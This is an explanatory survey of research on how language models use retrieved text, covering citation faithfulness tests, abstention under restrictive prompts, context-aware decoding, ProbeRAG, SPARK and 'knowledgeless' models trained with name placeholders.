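Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They gave the model real user questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the model again. The phrase alone added no relevant information to that passage, so they treated a citation to the passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

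They planted the phrase in three kinds of passage. When the passage was random, the model cited it in 116 of the 936 reruns where the phrase reappeared in the answer, or 12%. The rate was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for something else. The paper's abstract presents the highest rate as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. But that rate comes from tests with planted phrases, and the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalized could be much higher or lower.

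Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and got much lower rates. In one of their examples, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

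Citations moved in this way for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims, depending on the question set, when the passages came from Wikipedia. The rate was 2.9% when they came from other websites. The two studies differ in their models, how they chose the planted words and which reruns they counted, so it is hard to say why the rates differ so much.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original study lacked, in which they planted nothing. It matters most for passages that the model already cited for another claim. Without the planting, the model cited all of these passages somewhere in its answer, because the researchers had selected them on that basis. The 79–90% that it cited after the planting is therefore not evidence that planting causes citations. When the researchers counted only citations for the claim in question, the planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

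They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more. It also gave the agents fixed passages, whereas in training they had run their own searches.

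The planting test can also be read another way. The cartoon summary does contain the words of the claim after the planting, so a model told to answer from the passages could cite it without breaking any rule. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies. The test also tracks the citation, not the answer, so the model may have taken "Heath Ledger" from the article about Ledger in both runs and gotten only the citation wrong.

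van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a sentence that gave the answer and once with an unrelated sentence. Then they copied some of the model's internal numbers from one run into the other and checked whether its next token was more likely to open a citation or to end the sentence.

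The word "Uganda" in the question was the same in both runs, but copying the model's internal state at that word was enough to restore or remove the citation, apparently because the state encoded that the same name had appeared in the document. The state at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% made more than 90% of the missing citations appear, with little effect on the answers' accuracy.

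This suggests that the model can produce the answer and the citation by partly separate routes. But matching names was a good strategy in this test, because the unrelated sentences were about other things. A sentence about Uganda's lakes would be harder, because it has the right name but not the capital.

### Can a model rely on the text too much?

In *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026), a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered factual questions under three conditions. Each condition had 147 runs on only 37 different questions.

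| What the model received | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 83.7% | 0% |
| Passages retrieved for the question | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| True passages on other topics | 0% | 100% |

The model never gave an answer when it had the off-topic passages, although it had answered most of the same questions correctly without any text. Even the retrieved passages made some answers worse. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory but "Not enough information" when the retrieved passages didn't mention the team.

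The instructions explain much of the difference. With passages, the prompt instructed the model to answer only from them and to reply "Not enough information" if they were insufficient. Without passages, it instructed the model to use its own knowledge. The 147 abstentions were therefore correct under the instructions, and are failures only for a user who would have accepted an answer from memory. Fasolino also notes that the questions concern well-known things that the model had probably learned about, so the results may not carry over to obscure facts such as Tessaro's birthday, where abstaining would not sacrifice a correct answer.

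The result shows that a plain instruction can make a small model depend heavily on its input. By contrast, Joren and colleagues found that some models abstain less often when they have a text, even one that doesn't settle the question.

If a developer tells the model to answer only from the retrieved text, the model gives no answer when the page it needs is missing. A looser instruction lets it fill the gap from memory, but the reader may not be able to tell which parts of the answer came from the page.

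### Giving the text more weight

A developer can also change how the model picks its tokens. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a method called context-aware decoding. At each step, the software runs the model twice, with and without the text, and favours the tokens that the text made more likely:

new p(token) ∝ p(token | text, question) × [p(token | text, question) / p(token | question)]^α

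Both probabilities also depend on the answer so far. The sign ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Their example is the question of how many football World Cups Argentina has won. The supplied text lists 1978, 1986 and 2022, but an early LLaMA model still answered "Two", which was right until 2022. Suppose the model's probabilities are as follows, treating all other answers as one token:

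| Answer | Without the text | With the text | Corrected, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Three | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For "Three", the calculation is 0.40 × (0.40/0.10) = 1.6. For "Two", it is 0.50 × (0.50/0.80) = 0.31, and for the rest it is 0.1. Dividing each result by the sum of the three gives the last column. The text had made "Three" four times as likely, and the correction amplifies that increase enough to put "Three" clearly ahead of "Two".

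Shi and colleagues point out that image generators use a nearly identical formula to make a picture follow a caption. Diffusion posterior sampling computes its correction from the measurement operator, whereas context-aware decoding takes both probabilities from the language model. If the model misreads the page, the correction strengthens the misreading. If the page doesn't affect the model's probabilities, their ratio is 1 for every token and the correction has no effect.

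The method worked well on the models of its time. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on documents in which researchers had swapped the names, and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the original documents. But the score of FLAN-T5 11B, one of the instruction-trained models, fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original documents.

It did worse on newer models in the tests reported in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*. The table shows how often each model gave the altered answer to single-fact questions.

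| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt, ordinary decoding | 49.0% | 64.2% |
| Context-aware decoding | 38.1% | 62.0% |
| A version that adapts its strength to the conflict | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| A specially worded prompt | 67.4% | 69.2% |
| The paper's own method, ProbeRAG | 91.7% | 94.3% |

ProbeRAG first breaks the retrieved text into single statements and keeps the ones most relevant to the question. A small probe then uses the model's hidden states to find statements that conflict with the model's memory. The researchers had found that hidden states for conflicting and agreeing statements form separate clusters. Finally, ProbeRAG fine-tunes the model to give the conflicting statements more attention.

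These percentages measure obedience to the text. A model that scored 100% would also repeat a mistyped birthday from a family-tree site every time.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, try to adjust the balance in both directions. They act on the model's feed-forward layers, which many researchers think hold much of its factual knowledge. Normally each of these layers adds its output to the model's running internal state. SPARK multiplies that output by a factor first:

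new state = old state + factor × layer output

A factor of 1 leaves the influence of stored knowledge unchanged, a smaller one reduces it, and a larger one increases it. A small added component computes the factor for each layer and token. The researchers train only this component, rewarding answers that match a reference. They report gains of up to 3.49% over competing methods. Increasing the factor could help when the retrieved text is poor, but the component has to estimate the text's quality from the model's internal state, without outside evidence.

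### Models that learn few facts

The most direct way to keep a model from answering from memory instead of the retrieved text is to give it fewer facts to memorise in training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other things in the training texts with placeholders such as PERSON184. A model can still learn from these texts how sentences about births are written, but it can't easily learn who was born when. When someone asks a question, software replaces the names in the question and the retrieved document with placeholders too, then puts the real names back into the answer.

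They trained each such model alongside an ordinary one with the same architecture and the same amount of data. These are the results for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens:

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA questions, from memory | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| LAMA questions, with a text | 36.6% | 42.4% |
| SQuAD questions, from memory | 24.7% | 1.1% |
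| SQuAD questions, with a text | 47.7% | 53.8% |

The method itself causes part of the sharp drop in closed-book accuracy. If the software turns "When was Albert Einstein born?" into "When was PERSON1 born?", no model could answer from memory. The gains when the model is given a text are more informative, because the placeholders help it find the answer only by removing the influence of familiar names.

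The knowledgeless model was also better calibrated. Cohen and colleagues grouped answers by the model's confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which was 8.3 percentage points for the knowledgeless model and 11.5 for the ordinary one. The questions came with a text, so this result doesn't show how well calibrated either model is in closed-book answering.

With passages from a Wikipedia search, the knowledgeless model scored 44.9 on the Natural Questions test, and the ordinary model scored 35.7. The knowledgeless model also abstained more often, on 19% of questions compared with 11% for the ordinary model. In a separate test where searching was optional, the share of unsupported answers fell from 21.5% to 13.2%.

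These models are small, with at most 3 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, and the researchers fine-tuned each one for each test. The software that finds names misses about 13% of them and leaves dates and numbers in place. It isn't clear whether a much larger model trained this way would still learn as few facts, or whether it could match an ordinary model on harder tasks.

Ignorance also has a drawback, because a model that has never learned where Amritsar is has no basis for rejecting a page that puts it in Illinois. Placeholders also don't distinguish people who share a name. If the model is given a page about the cyclist Maria Tessaro, the cyclist would get the same placeholder as the schoolteacher, and only the rest of the text could show that they are different people.

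### Are memory, search and reading separate abilities?

The scores that Cheng and colleagues published for 15 models in December 2025 give little sign that the models with the best memories are also the best at using documents. This suggests that answering from a text is not mostly a matter of general ability. OpenAI's o3 had the fourth-best score from memory (57.1%) but the second-worst on supplied documents (36.2%). GPT-5 mini had the second-worst score from memory (16.0%) but scored 67.9% with search, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

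The rank correlation calculated from the scores of all 15 models (1 means identical rankings) is 0.28 between memory and supplied documents, 0.23 between memory and search, and 0.04 between search and supplied documents. These values are rough because there are so few models and many of their scores are close together.

The tests also select their questions differently, which affects the rankings. For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all answered wrongly. For the search test, they dropped questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. That model then came last of the 15 with search, perhaps partly because the filter had removed the questions the model could answer from memory.

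The scoring also differs. A short answer from memory or search only has to match a reference answer, but a long answer about a document can fail because one sentence strays from the document or because the answer doesn't properly address the request.

GPT-5 mini's results show how much abstention can matter. It declined to answer 67.6% of the memory questions but only 22.5% of the search questions. When it answered, it was right 49.6% of the time from memory and 87.5% of the time with search. Access to pages probably accounts for much of this improvement. But a correct answer on the search test may still come from memory, since a model may remember a fact that Gemini 2.5 Flash did not.
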